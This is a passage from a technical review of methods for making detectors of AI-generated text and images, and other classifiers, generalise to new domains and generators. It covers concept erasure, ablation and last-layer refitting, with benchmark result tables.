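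The 9-point gain came from switching off individually selected heads, which raised accuracy on GPT-3D over all shifts from 70.1% to 79.2%. But the researchers chose the heads using a validation set with samples from every domain and generator in GPT-3D, so the test included no new domains or generators. The result shows that RoBERTa's embeddings contain information useful for detection in all six settings, but not that someone could find it without data from those settings. Switching off the same heads on SemEval lowered accuracy across generators from 82.8% to 80.0%.

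To choose coordinates, Kuznetsov and colleagues used a greedy search on two domains, Wikipedia and Reddit:

1. Train a detector on Wikipedia with one of the 768 coordinates left out, test it on Reddit, and repeat for each coordinate.
2. Permanently remove the coordinate whose absence gives the highest accuracy on Reddit.
3. Continue until one coordinate is left, then go back to the point where accuracy was highest and list the coordinates removed by then.
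4. Repeat the search from Reddit to Wikipedia, and delete only the coordinates that are on both lists.

The search trains about 295,000 classifiers in each direction, which gives it many chances to fit chance patterns in the data. Wikipedia and Reddit are also two of GPT-3D's three test domains. For BERT, deleting the selected coordinates raised accuracy over all shifts from 71.1% to 85.2%, the 14-point gain reported in the abstract. For RoBERTa, the same procedure raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

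Removing the selected heads or coordinates helped less on other data. Deleting the coordinates raised RoBERTa's accuracy in the SemEval domain test by 1.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. When the detector was trained on GPT-3D and tested across domains on SemEval, accuracy fell slightly, from 76.4% to 75.6% with the selected heads turned off and to 75.4% with the selected coordinates deleted.

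Kuznetsov and colleagues then ran Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks on BERT to see what the deleted coordinates had contained. Accuracy fell on all ten tasks:

| Probing task | All coordinates | Selected coordinates deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 73.8% | 44.1% |
| TopConst | 60.7% | 36.7% |
| Object number | 82.9% | 65.7% |
| Word content | 24.5% | 8.4% |
| Subject number | 87.3% | 72.7% |
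| Tree depth | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Bigram shift | 86.9% | 78.3% |
| Clause inversion | 64.0% | 56.3% |
| Tense | 89.2% | 82.7% |
| Odd word out | 64.6% | 60.4% |

The search used no information about grammar, but it removed much of the information about length, syntax and vocabulary, and less of the information about errors. This broadly agrees with the erasure results, although any large deletion would lower probe accuracy to some extent. The results differ on sentence length, because probe accuracy for sentence length fell the most here, but erasing sentence length from RoBERTa with LEACE made no difference to transfer.

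### Weak gains on other encoders

The researchers repeated the GPT-3D tests with three other models. BERT resembles RoBERTa in design and size. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, and the smaller MiniCPM are decoders. Decoders are built to generate text, and the vector they compute for each token depends only on the tokens before it. The table shows accuracy over all shifts.

| Edit | RoBERTa | BERT | Phi-2 | MiniCPM |
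|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 71.1% | 86.7% | 80.5% |
| TopConst erased | 73.1% | 70.9% | 86.1% | 80.2% |
| Tree depth erased | 72.0% | 71.8% | 87.0% | 80.6% |
| Layer 1 heads off | 72.9% | 69.3% | 78.0% | 56.3% |
| Selected heads off | 79.2% | 73.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Selected coordinates deleted | 72.8% | 85.2% | 86.7% | not reported |

Erasing TopConst helped only RoBERTa. Erasing tree depth gave small gains on all four models, but less than one point on every model except RoBERTa. Switching to a larger model improved results far more. Unedited Phi-2 beat every edited version of RoBERTa and BERT, including those tuned on the test domains.

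Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of encoders and decoders, suggesting that encoders separate elementary features into individual coordinates and heads. The comparison can't establish this, because both decoders started from higher accuracy and so had less room to improve. BERT, an encoder, also gained nothing from erasing TopConst.

### Does syntax differ by domain?

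Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that erasing syntax helps because AI and human texts differ in sentence structure in ways that depend on the domain and the generator. A detector trained on arXiv would then learn a syntactic difference that is absent or reversed on WikiHow, and erasing syntax would force it to use other features.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The gains were largest for detectors trained on Wikipedia and arXiv, so the syntactic cues these detectors learned seem to have been particularly misleading on other kinds of text. Erasing sentence length had no effect, so the benefit of erasing tree depth can't come simply from longer sentences having deeper trees.

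*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) later provided more direct evidence. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The researchers extracted such features from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and tested how well each one alone separated human from AI text. They described each feature by looking at the texts that activated it. A feature for overcomplicated syntax was a cue specific to arXiv, and other domains had their own cues, such as excessive detail in finance and speculative links on Reddit.

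They also found features that worked across many domains and modern generators, and one of the strongest responded to excessive complexity. If complex writing is a cue that transfers, erasing everything related to syntax removes that useful cue along with the misleading ones, which could help explain why the average gain was small. For some older generators, though, even the most general features did worse than chance.

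The results on BERT are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Deleting the selected coordinates removed much of BERT's information about top constituents and raised accuracy by 14 points, but erasing top constituents directly lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. So this syntactic information was not the main reason the coordinates were harmful. Also, according to the explanation, syntactic differences vary between generators, yet erasing top constituents barely changed accuracy on new generators. The explanation is reasonable for domain shift with RoBERTa, but a proper test would measure how human and AI texts differ along the erased directions in each domain, and whether those differences predict which transfers improve.

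### Detectors built for transfer in 2025 and 2026

Detectors still struggle with new domains and generators. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on texts from 41 generators. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed AI texts and false alarms, was 0.980 on data like the training data and 0.752 on the hardest unseen test set. Combining detectors makes scores vary less across domains, but the scores are still not high. *FIBER* (2026), which merges evidence from several detectors, had F1 scores of 0.549 to 0.747 across four domains, while one individual detector in the same comparison ranged from 0.094 to 0.784.

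Most recent attempts to solve the problem change how the detector learns instead of erasing a concept from finished embeddings. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) split BERT's output into two branches, one that predicts whether a text is human or AI and one that predicts which generator wrote it. They compress both branches so that each keeps little beyond what its own task needs, and mix features between texts to break remaining links. Finally, they use an adversarial step to push generator information out of the detection branch.

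Pu and colleagues trained their detector on six families of generators and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each family. It averaged 88.1% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The gain was 8 points on FLAN-T5, the hardest family, and 0.5 on the easiest. When they added the components one at a time, compression helped most, and the adversarial step added 2.1 points on FLAN-T5 and 0.8 on OPT, another family. Training on five generator families instead of two, with the same number of texts, raised accuracy on OPT from 73.1% to 83.2% with their method and from 72.8% to 78.1% with BERT.

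Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models*, take a similar approach to shifts in both generator and domain. Their detector learns separate embeddings for a text's author and its domain. Training then pulls together the embeddings of AI texts across generators and domains, and separately those of human texts across domains.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, argue for keeping domain-specific cues. In a pilot study, they found that detectors trained on a single domain caught some texts from an unseen domain that a detector trained on several domains missed. Their system therefore combines shared networks with small separate ones for each training domain, and learns from detection results which to use for each new text. On five unseen domains, its average F1 was 85.7, compared with 83.5 without the domain-specific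 networks and 79.9 for RoBERTa alone. So cues from one domain can still help in another if the system learns when to use them, whereas erasure removes the same cues for every text.

Other work changes the detector's input or its training data. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WAVEDETECT*, look for rhythms in the probabilities a language model assigns to successive tokens, without using embeddings. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) matches the lengths of human and AI texts in its data so that detectors can't use length as a shortcut. Matching requires only that the data include enough texts of each length, and it leaves the embeddings intact.

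Dugan and colleagues came closest to removing named concepts. They trained a logistic regression on sparse-autoencoder features, keeping only those whose written descriptions accurately predicted when they were active. With features from a Gemma model that had not been fine-tuned for detection, this classifier had an F1 of 92.2 on the unseen test set, compared with 75.2 for the fine-tuned detector. On familiar data, it scored lower than the detector, at 91.0 against 98.0. Removing the poorly described features did not change the score on the unseen test set, so the advantage came from using the original model's features, not from removing some of them.

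Such a classifier lets a person inspect and delete individual features, but it is difficult to decide which ones are spurious. In a collection of peer reviews, a double colon after a bold heading appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. This pattern could result from one particular prompt, or GPT-4o could produce it consistently across prompts. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk may be a legitimate cue if it appears consistently in AI text across contexts.

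Smirnov's work raises a more basic difficulty, which is that the cue one would most like to erase may also be the one that transfers. The cue is typicality, roughly how predictable a text is to a language model. AI text tends to be typical, but so does careful, formal human prose. One detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other sources to catch 90% of the text from unseen generators. When Smirnov matched the human and AI test texts for typicality, the detector's AUROC on unseen generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58. (AUROC is the probability that an AI text gets a higher score than a human one, so 0.5 is chance.) Typicality therefore helps a detector recognize text from new generators but misleads it about new human writers.

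LEACE removed the typicality direction almost perfectly without reducing detection of unseen generators. But with the threshold set to catch 90% of AI text, false alarms on formal essays rose by 10.7 percentage points instead of falling. Smirnov's claim that typicality is the only signal that transfers fits poorly with the fact that detectors still recognized unseen generators after its linear removal. Smirnov accepts that removing the direction from a finished detector doesn't change how well it separates AI from human text, but found that penalizing typicality during training lowered AUROC on unseen generators from 0.94 to 0.36. On familiar data, AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

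## Removing image content from detectors of AI-generated pictures

Like text detectors, detectors of AI-generated pictures often fail on generators absent from their training data. One suspected cause is that they rely on content, meaning what a picture shows. In *DGS-Net*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on automatically written captions instead of the pictures, and it still told real from AI-generated pictures with about 60% accuracy. Content therefore partly predicts the label in such data, but the link may not hold for another generator or another collection of photographs.

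Largely the same researchers had already tried to erase content. *NS-Net* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), first posted in August 2025, starts from CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. UnivFD, a well-known earlier detector, is a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings.

To see what these embeddings emphasise, the researchers compared 1,000 real photographs with 1,000 pictures generated by SDXL. In a two-dimensional plot, the two sets formed separate clusters when the prompts were unrelated to the photographs, but overlapped when the prompts were captions of those photographs. This suggests that the embeddings mainly reflect image content, though a classifier may still find differences that aren't visible in two dimensions.

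### From captions to a null space

NS-Net processes a batch of pictures as follows:

1. Cut each picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Keep the squares with the most and the least varied frequencies, and shuffle them into a new picture of the size CLIP requires.
2. Compute an embedding u of the new picture with CLIP's image encoder. The encoder's original weights stay fixed, but training adjusts small matrices added to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).
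3. Write a caption for each picture with BLIP, a captioning model, and embed the captions with CLIP's unchanged text encoder.
4. Stack the caption embeddings as the rows of a matrix V and compute its singular value decomposition, V = MΣNᵀ. The columns of N are directions at right angles to each other. Those with nonzero singular values span the captions. The rest, collected in a matrix Ñ, span the captions' null space.
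5. Replace each image embedding u by its projection ÑÑᵀu.
6. Train on the projected embeddings with two losses. A contrastive loss, with 80% of the weight, pulls embeddings with the same label together and pushes real and AI-generated pictures apart. An ordinary classification loss for the final linear layer has the other 20%.

Unlike INLP's null-space projection, this projection needs no concept labels, which is useful because a picture can show almost anything. The captions can represent content because CLIP was trained to align its image and text encoders, so a caption's embedding should point in roughly the same direction as the content part of the picture's embedding. A caption is unlikely to mention the faint texture irregularities that a generator leaves behind, so the projection should preserve them.

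This reasoning has two weak points. A one-sentence caption omits most of what a picture shows. The caption may also contain evidence about the label, for example if BLIP calls something a digital rendering. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose linear layer is initialized with the text embeddings of "AI generated" and "a real photo", which suggests that some text directions are useful for detection.

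### A subspace that changes with the batch

LEACE and INLP fit one edit and apply it to every input, whereas NS-Net removes a different set of dimensions for each batch. With 32 pictures per batch, its projection removes at most 32 of the embedding's 768 dimensions.

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, for cats, dogs and traces of a generator. A cat picture is at (3, 1, 1) and a dog picture at (1, 3, 1), and their captions point along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the two pictures share a batch, the projection removes both caption directions, and both pictures end up at (0, 0, 1). If each picture is processed alone, the projection removes only its own caption's direction. The cat picture then ends up at (0, 1, 1) and the dog picture at (1, 0, 1), so a classifier can still tell them apart.

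At test time, BLIP captions each new picture, and NS-Net computes the projection from the caption. The paper doesn't specify whether NS-Net still stacks captions in batches. If it does, a picture's score depends on which other pictures are in its batch. If not, the projection removes only one direction, far fewer than in training. The difference may be small in practice. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (Shuai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also estimates a content subspace from each batch, though from image features instead of captions. Over 11 sets of face forgeries, its detector's average AUROC was 92.7% with batches and 92.4% with one picture at a time.

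The NS-Net paper tests whether the projection removes content using zero-shot classification on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Zero-shot classification compares a picture's embedding with the text embedding of each category name and chooses the closest. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 15.4%, so the projection removed a lot of content, but accuracy was still about 150 times what guessing would give. The test is also lenient, because zero-shot classification relies on text directions, the kind that the projection removes. A new linear probe trained on the projected embeddings might recover much more of the content.

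### How much of the gain comes from erasure

NS-Net's training data came from two generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) assembled the data for their benchmark AIGIBench and describe it in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* as 144,000 images of cars, cats, chairs and horses. Tests on four benchmarks covered 47 generators, including newer diffusion models and models that build a picture piece by piece, as language models build text.

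The researchers tested the three main components separately and together on two of the benchmarks:

| Components | AIGCDetectBench | AIGIBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| Patch selection | 82.8% | 74.7% |
| Contrastive training | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Null-space projection | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Patch selection and contrastive training | 87.5% | 80.4% |
| All three | 93.2% | 87.0% |

Projection alone added 4.1 and 8.4 points, more than any other single component, though contrastive training added nearly as much. Adding projection to the other two components gained 5.7 and 6.6 points. These gains are much larger than the 0.3 points that LEACE added for text detectors on new generators.

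However, the researchers didn't try removing random directions, or the directions of captions belonging to other pictures. Because the projection changes with every batch, it might work partly like dropout, by preventing the detector from relying on any one direction. Swapping the captioning model made little difference on AIGCDetectBench, where accuracy was 93.2% with BLIP or Qwen-7B and 91.2% with ClipCap. The method therefore doesn't depend on BLIP, but this comparison doesn't test whether the captions have to match the pictures.

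The averages also give little weight to false alarms. On AIGCDetectBench, they combine the accuracy scores on 17 sets of AI-generated pictures with a single accuracy score for real ones, so real pictures count for one eighteenth of the result. A detector can therefore raise its average by labelling more pictures as AI-generated.

The same caution applies to the experiment in which the researchers added the projection to existing detectors and measured how many pictures from eight diffusion generators they caught:

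| Detector | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 66.8% | 80.7% |
| VIB-Net | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| NS-Net | 89.6% | 94.7% |

The gain for UnivFD is the clearest evidence for erasure, since that detector has no other means of suppressing image content. Most of the gain came from pictures made by two generators, ADM (from 12.7% to 59.5% detected) and VQDM (from 45.6% to 81.4%), while detection of GLIDE's pictures fell slightly. VIB-Net already suppresses information about object categories, which may explain why it gained only 2.2 points. But the comparison doesn't include accuracy on real pictures, so some of the improvement could come from more false alarms.

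### Deepfakes and pictures from the internet

NS-Net detected 60.6% of the deepfakes in AIGCDetectBench, compared with 90.6% for VIB-Net. NS-Net's results on AIGIBench leave out ten of the benchmark's 25 test sets, including all five made by face-swapping programs. Face swaps are hard for other detectors too. None of the 11 detectors that Li and colleagues tested detected more than 23.2% of the pictures made by BlendFace, one of those programs.

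NS-Net did even worse on AI-generated pictures that people had posted online. Li and colleagues collected one set from X, Facebook and Reddit by searching for hashtags such as #aiart, and another from the art communities ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib. NS-Net detected 18.4% of the first set and 8.9% of the second. It also wrongly flagged 12% of real pictures on average across the benchmark, so it was apparently no better than guessing on the second set. Most other detectors did about as badly. UnivFD, which erases nothing, detected the most, at 55.5% and 51.2%, but it also wrongly flagged 26.8% of real pictures.

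Compression may be part of the explanation. Erasing content leaves a detector more dependent on fine visual traces, which compression and resizing can damage. Compressing the test pictures as JPEG files at quality 75 lowered NS-Net's accuracy from 93.2% to 79.6% on AIGCDetectBench and from 87.0% to 66.9% on AIGIBench. Compression is probably not the only cause, because online pictures also come from many unknown generators and show far more than four kinds of object.

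### Effort keeps the content

The opposite approach also transfers well. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, introduced Effort, a detector that preserves what CLIP has learned about content and learns signs of forgery in separate directions. (Zhiyuan Yan led this work and Jiazhen Yan led NS-Net.)

They argue that the main danger is learning too little. AI-generated training pictures are much less varied than real ones, so a detector quickly learns a few telltale patterns and treats everything else as real. In one detector trained in the usual way, two directions accounted for nearly all the variation in the embeddings. Effort prevents this collapse by limiting how training can change CLIP:

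1. Take the weight matrix W of a linear layer in CLIP's attention blocks and compute its singular value decomposition.
2. Freeze the part of W with the largest singular values, which the researchers assume holds most of the pretrained knowledge.
3. Train only the small remaining part, with a penalty that keeps its directions at right angles to the frozen ones.
4. Add a second penalty that keeps the overall size of the weights close to its original value.

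Training a single direction per matrix worked best. After training on ProGAN pictures, this version averaged 95.2% accuracy on 19 test sets from various generators. The best LoRA version reached 93.5%, full fine-tuning 86.2%, and a linear classifier on frozen CLIP 81.0%. When trained on deepfakes, Effort averaged an AUROC of 0.917 on seven unfamiliar deepfake datasets, compared with 0.878 for the best earlier detector.

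The researchers attribute this to a richer embedding space. On faces, 160 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in frozen CLIP's embeddings, compared with 159 for Effort, 137 for LoRA and 57 for full fine-tuning. The explanation is weaker for general pictures, because Effort kept 316 of 479 directions, only slightly more than LoRA's 304.

### Whether content has to be erased

Jiazhen Yan and colleagues retrained Effort on their own data, which allows a direct comparison on AIGCDetectBench:

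| Test pictures | NS-Net | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Midjourney | 77.4% | 44.2% |
| ADM | 85.3% | 53.1% |
| DALL-E 2 | 98.8% | 75.8% |
| Generated faces (WFIR) | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| Deepfakes | 60.6% | 76.6% |
| Average accuracy | 93.2% | 87.8% |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 99.7% |

NS-Net's average accuracy is 5.4 points higher than Effort's, but the lead would shrink to about two points if real and AI-generated pictures counted equally. Effort has slightly higher average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks AI-generated pictures above real ones across all possible thresholds. Effort therefore separates the two kinds of picture about as well, but gives many AI-generated ones scores just below the threshold. *When Semantics Regulate* (Chu, You and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in other detectors, whose accuracy drops sharply on new data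 while their average precision stays high. Erasing content may help mainly by keeping scores on the right side of a fixed threshold, which matters in practice because users can't adjust the threshold for a generator they don't know about.

Together, the results imply that a detector can transfer well without erasing content, as long as something else stops it from depending on a few patterns in its training data. NS-Net does this by blocking directions that might serve as shortcuts, and Effort does it by restricting what training can change. The two methods are less opposed than they appear, because nobody has shown that the caption directions NS-Net removes from embeddings hold the same information as the largest components of the weight matrices, which Effort preserves.

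Shuai and colleagues dispute Effort's premise and argue for partial erasure. In one test, they found the main directions in which CLIP's average embeddings of different people vary, shrank each embedding's component along those directions, and trained a linear classifier on face forgeries. Shrinking the component by 80% raised the score on one unfamiliar dataset from 66.4 to 67.8. On another, shrinking it by 20% worked best, raising the score from 65.7 to 67.0. These gains are small and follow no clear trend, and the test did not include random directions for comparison.

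Their explanation is that some information serves both content recognition and forgery detection. Let a be the harm from keeping content, b the harm from losing this shared information, and c the harm from misidentifying the content subspace. If each harm grows with the square of the fraction kept or removed, the best fraction to remove is a/(a + b + c), so complete removal is best only if b and c are zero. The formula depends on the assumption that the harms are quadratic, but it clarifies the trade-off. Their full detector, which suppresses content in CLIP's last four layers, averaged 97.3% on 19 test sets, compared with 95.2% for Effort.

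Other detectors combine the two approaches. Chu and colleagues shuffle the patches of training pictures, which breaks up the scene, but freeze CLIP's deep layers to preserve their representation of content. In preliminary tests, shuffling raised accuracy on unfamiliar generators from 68% to 84% when they trained only the deep layers, and from about 67% to 75% when they trained earlier ones. Four detectors with other designs got worse with shuffling or failed to train, so disrupting content in the input seems to help only if the network already represents content well. *DGS-Net* suppresses only the caption-related directions that increase the detector's error. *OmniAID* (2025) trains separate components for flaws tied to particular kinds of content and for traces that appear in any picture.

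The strongest evidence that erasure is unnecessary comes from a detector that uses image content. In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the average embeddings of real and AI-generated pictures in each of 1,000 categories. The differences had a common direction, but apart from this shared direction, they were more alike among related categories, such as two kinds of bird, than among unrelated ones. So the signs of AI generation depend partly on what a picture shows. Their detector, PE-SMP, sorts pictures into 16 visual contexts and compares each picture with real and AI-generated examples from similar contexts.

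Guo and colleagues trained the detector only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and matching real pictures. Its accuracy, averaged equally over real and AI-generated pictures, was 95.0% on pictures from social media and 96.7% on those from art communities. Effort, retrained on the same data, reached only 61.0% and 59.8%, so keeping image content is not enough to solve the problem that NS-Net failed to solve.

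Much of PE-SMP's advantage comes from its newer and larger image encoder, Perception Encoder. A plain linear classifier on the same frozen embeddings averaged 88.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 97.2% for PE-SMP and 69.7% for Effort. When Guo and colleagues attached their classifier to CLIP instead, it averaged 71.8%. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) also tests linear classifiers on frozen modern encoders against specialised detectors. As with text detectors, a better encoder improved transfer more than any erasure method did.

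## Removing backgrounds from bird photographs

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting each bird onto a background and choosing how often the two would match. The background is therefore known to be the misleading content, whereas people who build detectors of AI-generated pictures can only guess what misleads their detectors. This makes Waterbirds a good test of whether an edit can remove one feature and leave another alone. Holstege and colleagues designed joint subspace estimation (JSE) for this problem, and it improved results on Waterbirds, while LEACE made them worse. Refitting the classifier on balanced data, without erasing anything, is simpler and does about as well as JSE.

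### Three datasets with an adjustable link

Holstege and colleagues made several versions of each of three datasets, in which the task label and the concept label agree for between 50% and 90% of training examples. In every version, the two labels agree for 50% of test examples, so a classifier that relies on the concept loses accuracy on the examples where they disagree.

For Waterbirds, the researchers placed cut-out birds on pictures of lakes and oceans or of broadleaf and bamboo forests, keeping the training set at 4,775 images. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour and the concept is gender. Only 1% of the pictures show blond men, so the researchers drew smaller samples of 4,500 training images in which half the people are blond. For MultiNLI, they used two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence as the concept instead of negation words, because a word like "never"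 may be a legitimate sign of contradiction.

They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the pictures and BERT on the sentences, with the spurious correlation in place. They then compressed the embeddings to 300 numbers for pictures and 100 for text, applied an erasure method and refitted the final classifier.

### Two classifiers at right angles

A concept probe can pick up task features, as Kumar and colleagues proved. JSE counters this by fitting a task classifier at the same time and forcing the two apart. It needs both task and concept labels, and works as follows:

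1. Fit two logistic regressions together, one that predicts the concept from a·z and one that predicts the task from b·z. Minimise the sum of their losses while keeping a and b at right angles.
2. If b passes the tests for a task direction, project it out of a working copy of the embeddings and fit both regressions again on that copy. Repeat until b fails.
3. If the latest a passes the tests for a concept direction, project it out of the embeddings themselves and return to step 1 with a fresh copy. If it fails, stop.
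4. Refit the task classifier on the edited embeddings.

Step 2 needs the inner loop because the direction a could be orthogonal to b and still overlap with a second task direction. The loop removes every task direction it can detect from the working copy, so a cannot overlap with any of them.

To test a direction v, JSE computes v·z for each embedding z and fits two logistic regressions on that number, one to predict the concept and one to predict the task. A concept direction must predict the concept better than a constant guess does, which is also INLP's criterion for continuing, and better than it predicts the task. For a task direction, the roles are reversed.

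"Better" here means a significantly lower log loss on validation data. Let d̄₁ to d̄₄ be the average differences in loss within the four combinations of task and concept label, with variances s₁² to s₄² and group sizes n₁ to n₄. The test statistic is

t = (d̄₁ + d̄₂ + d̄₃ + d̄₄) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + s₃²/n₃ + s₄²/n₄)

and a direction passes at the 5% level if t is below about −1.64. The four groups count equally however small they are. If 90% of birds match their backgrounds, a pure background direction also predicts the bird well on a simple average, and the comparison between concept and task becomes almost useless. With simple averages, JSE did worse on Waterbirds when the correlation was strong. The comparison can also mislead when one label is just easier to predict than the other, for which Holstege and colleagues suggest an optional correction.

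### Artificial embeddings, and what happens without right angles

The researchers also built artificial embeddings with 20 normally distributed coordinates, the first two of which, z₁ and z₂, have correlation ρ. z₁ determines the concept label and z₂ determines the task label, both with some noise.

With enough data, INLP's first probe should find z₁ almost exactly, but later rounds also remove z₂, which still predicts the concept through its correlation with z₁. INLP got worse with larger samples, which make the remaining correlation easier to detect. JSE's second criterion keeps it from removing z₂, since z₂ predicts the task better than it predicts the concept.

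LEACE fails as it did in the earlier two-feature example, by mixing the concept, with its sign reversed, into the task feature. The covariance between the embedding and the concept label is proportional to (1, ρ), so LEACE turns (z₁, z₂) into (0, z₂ − ρz₁). When ρ is 0.9, a classifier that uses the remaining coordinate should be about 72% accurate on test data in which z₁ and z₂ are independent. Holstege and colleagues measured accuracies of 72% with LEACE, 79% without erasure and 83% with JSE.

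These embeddings suit JSE because their concept and task directions are at right angles, as the method assumes. When the researchers set the angle to 75 degrees, JSE returned the best-fitting orthogonal pair, so it removed a little of the task direction and left a little of the concept. Its accuracy fell slightly but stayed above that of the other erasure methods. Those methods lost accuracy even when the features were uncorrelated, because part of the task direction lay along the concept direction and erasing the concept removed that part too.

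Holstege and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild in practice. A concept and a task usually each occupy many directions, so JSE only has to find informative parts of the two that happen to be orthogonal. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that such parts exist. Doubling one coordinate of every embedding changes the angles between directions, yet a refitted linear classifier can make the same predictions by halving that coordinate's weight.

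### Worst-group accuracy at each correlation strength

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data, averaged over five runs. The columns show how often the task and concept labels agree in training.

| Dataset | Method | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | No erasure | 87.3 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 72.4 |
| | INLP | 87.4 | 88.5 | 85.2 | 81.0 | 71.8 |
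| | RLACE | 87.5 | 86.0 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| | LEACE | 87.6 | 86.2 | 81.0 | 73.7 | 61.1 |
| | Adversarial | 87.5 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 70.2 |
| | JSE | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| CelebA | No erasure | 81.3 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 63.8 | 55.3 |
| | INLP | 81.3 | 81.9 | 73.6 | 64.7 | 57.4 |
| | RLACE | 82.0 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 64.6 | 57.2 |
| | LEACE | 82.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 65.8 | 59.6 |
| | Adversarial | 81.3 | 76.6 | 72.8 | 66.5 | 57.0 |
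| | JSE | 80.9 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 |
| MultiNLI | No erasure | 81.5 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 65.3 | 49.7 |
| | INLP | 81.5 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 57.6 | 48.1 |
| | RLACE | 81.5 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| | LEACE | 81.4 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.6 |
| | JSE | 81.4 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 70.9 | 63.4 |

On Waterbirds, JSE did as well when bird type and background agreed in 90% of images as when they were uncorrelated, while LEACE and RLACE fell 11 and 15 points below the unedited classifier. LEACE and RLACE also reversed which backgrounds led to more mistakes. Without erasure, the classifier recognised 98.4% of landbirds on land and 77.5% on water. After LEACE, it recognised 61.1% and 91.1%. In the refitted classifier, a land background counted as evidence *against* a landbird, the same effect that the term −ρz₁ has in the artificial embeddings.

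The same edit helped on MultiNLI, where at 90% agreement LEACE beat no erasure by 18 points and JSE by 4 points. The unedited classifier relied so heavily on the exclamation marks that even an edit that overcorrects was an improvement. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT had made the two concepts overlap in the embeddings, which would explain why JSE no longer did best.

Adversarial removal made little difference, although the adversary's accuracy on the pictures had fallen below 55%, a common criterion for success. On MultiNLI, the researchers couldn't get the adversary's accuracy that low with any setting they tried, so the table has no figures for adversarial removal on that dataset.

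Holstege and colleagues also repeated the clean-classifier test, using a BERT fine-tuned only on sentences without the exclamation marks. JSE did not lower the model's accuracy, but INLP, RLACE and LEACE did, and by more when the correlation in the data used for erasure was stronger. The LEACE result supports the earlier argument about group averages in a clean embedding.

JSE outperforms the other methods partly because it is the only one that uses the task labels to determine what to erase. The comparison omits LEACE fitted with equal weight on all four combinations of task and concept, the obvious alternative that uses the same labels.

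Removing several concepts is harder. In one CelebA experiment, both gender and glasses were correlated with hair colour. Removing gender alone with JSE raised the worst accuracy over combinations of hair colour and gender from 67.8% to 80.0%, while removing both gave 78.7%. For combinations of hair colour and glasses, removing glasses alone gave 74.2% and removing both gave 69.0%, though one of those combinations had only 30 test images.

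### Refitting without erasing

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training produces good features of both the bird and the background, but the last layer weights them badly. They therefore dispute that the embeddings need repair.

Their first piece of evidence comes from testing networks on the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures in which bird and background matched 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures but 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored slightly higher on them, at 95.5%. A network trained without any mismatched pictures still scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on ordinary pictures. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much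 weight.

The remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only the network's last layer with a new logistic regression, fitted to held-out examples in which all four groups are equally common. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. To use more of the data, Kirichenko and colleagues average ten such regressions, each fitted to a different balanced sample.

They compare it with group DRO and with "just train twice" (JTT), which trains a second network with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the standard datasets. MultiNLI here has three classes and uses negation as the concept, so its figures can't be compared with those above.

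| Method | Concept labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| JTT | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| DFR | Validation set, for fitting the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

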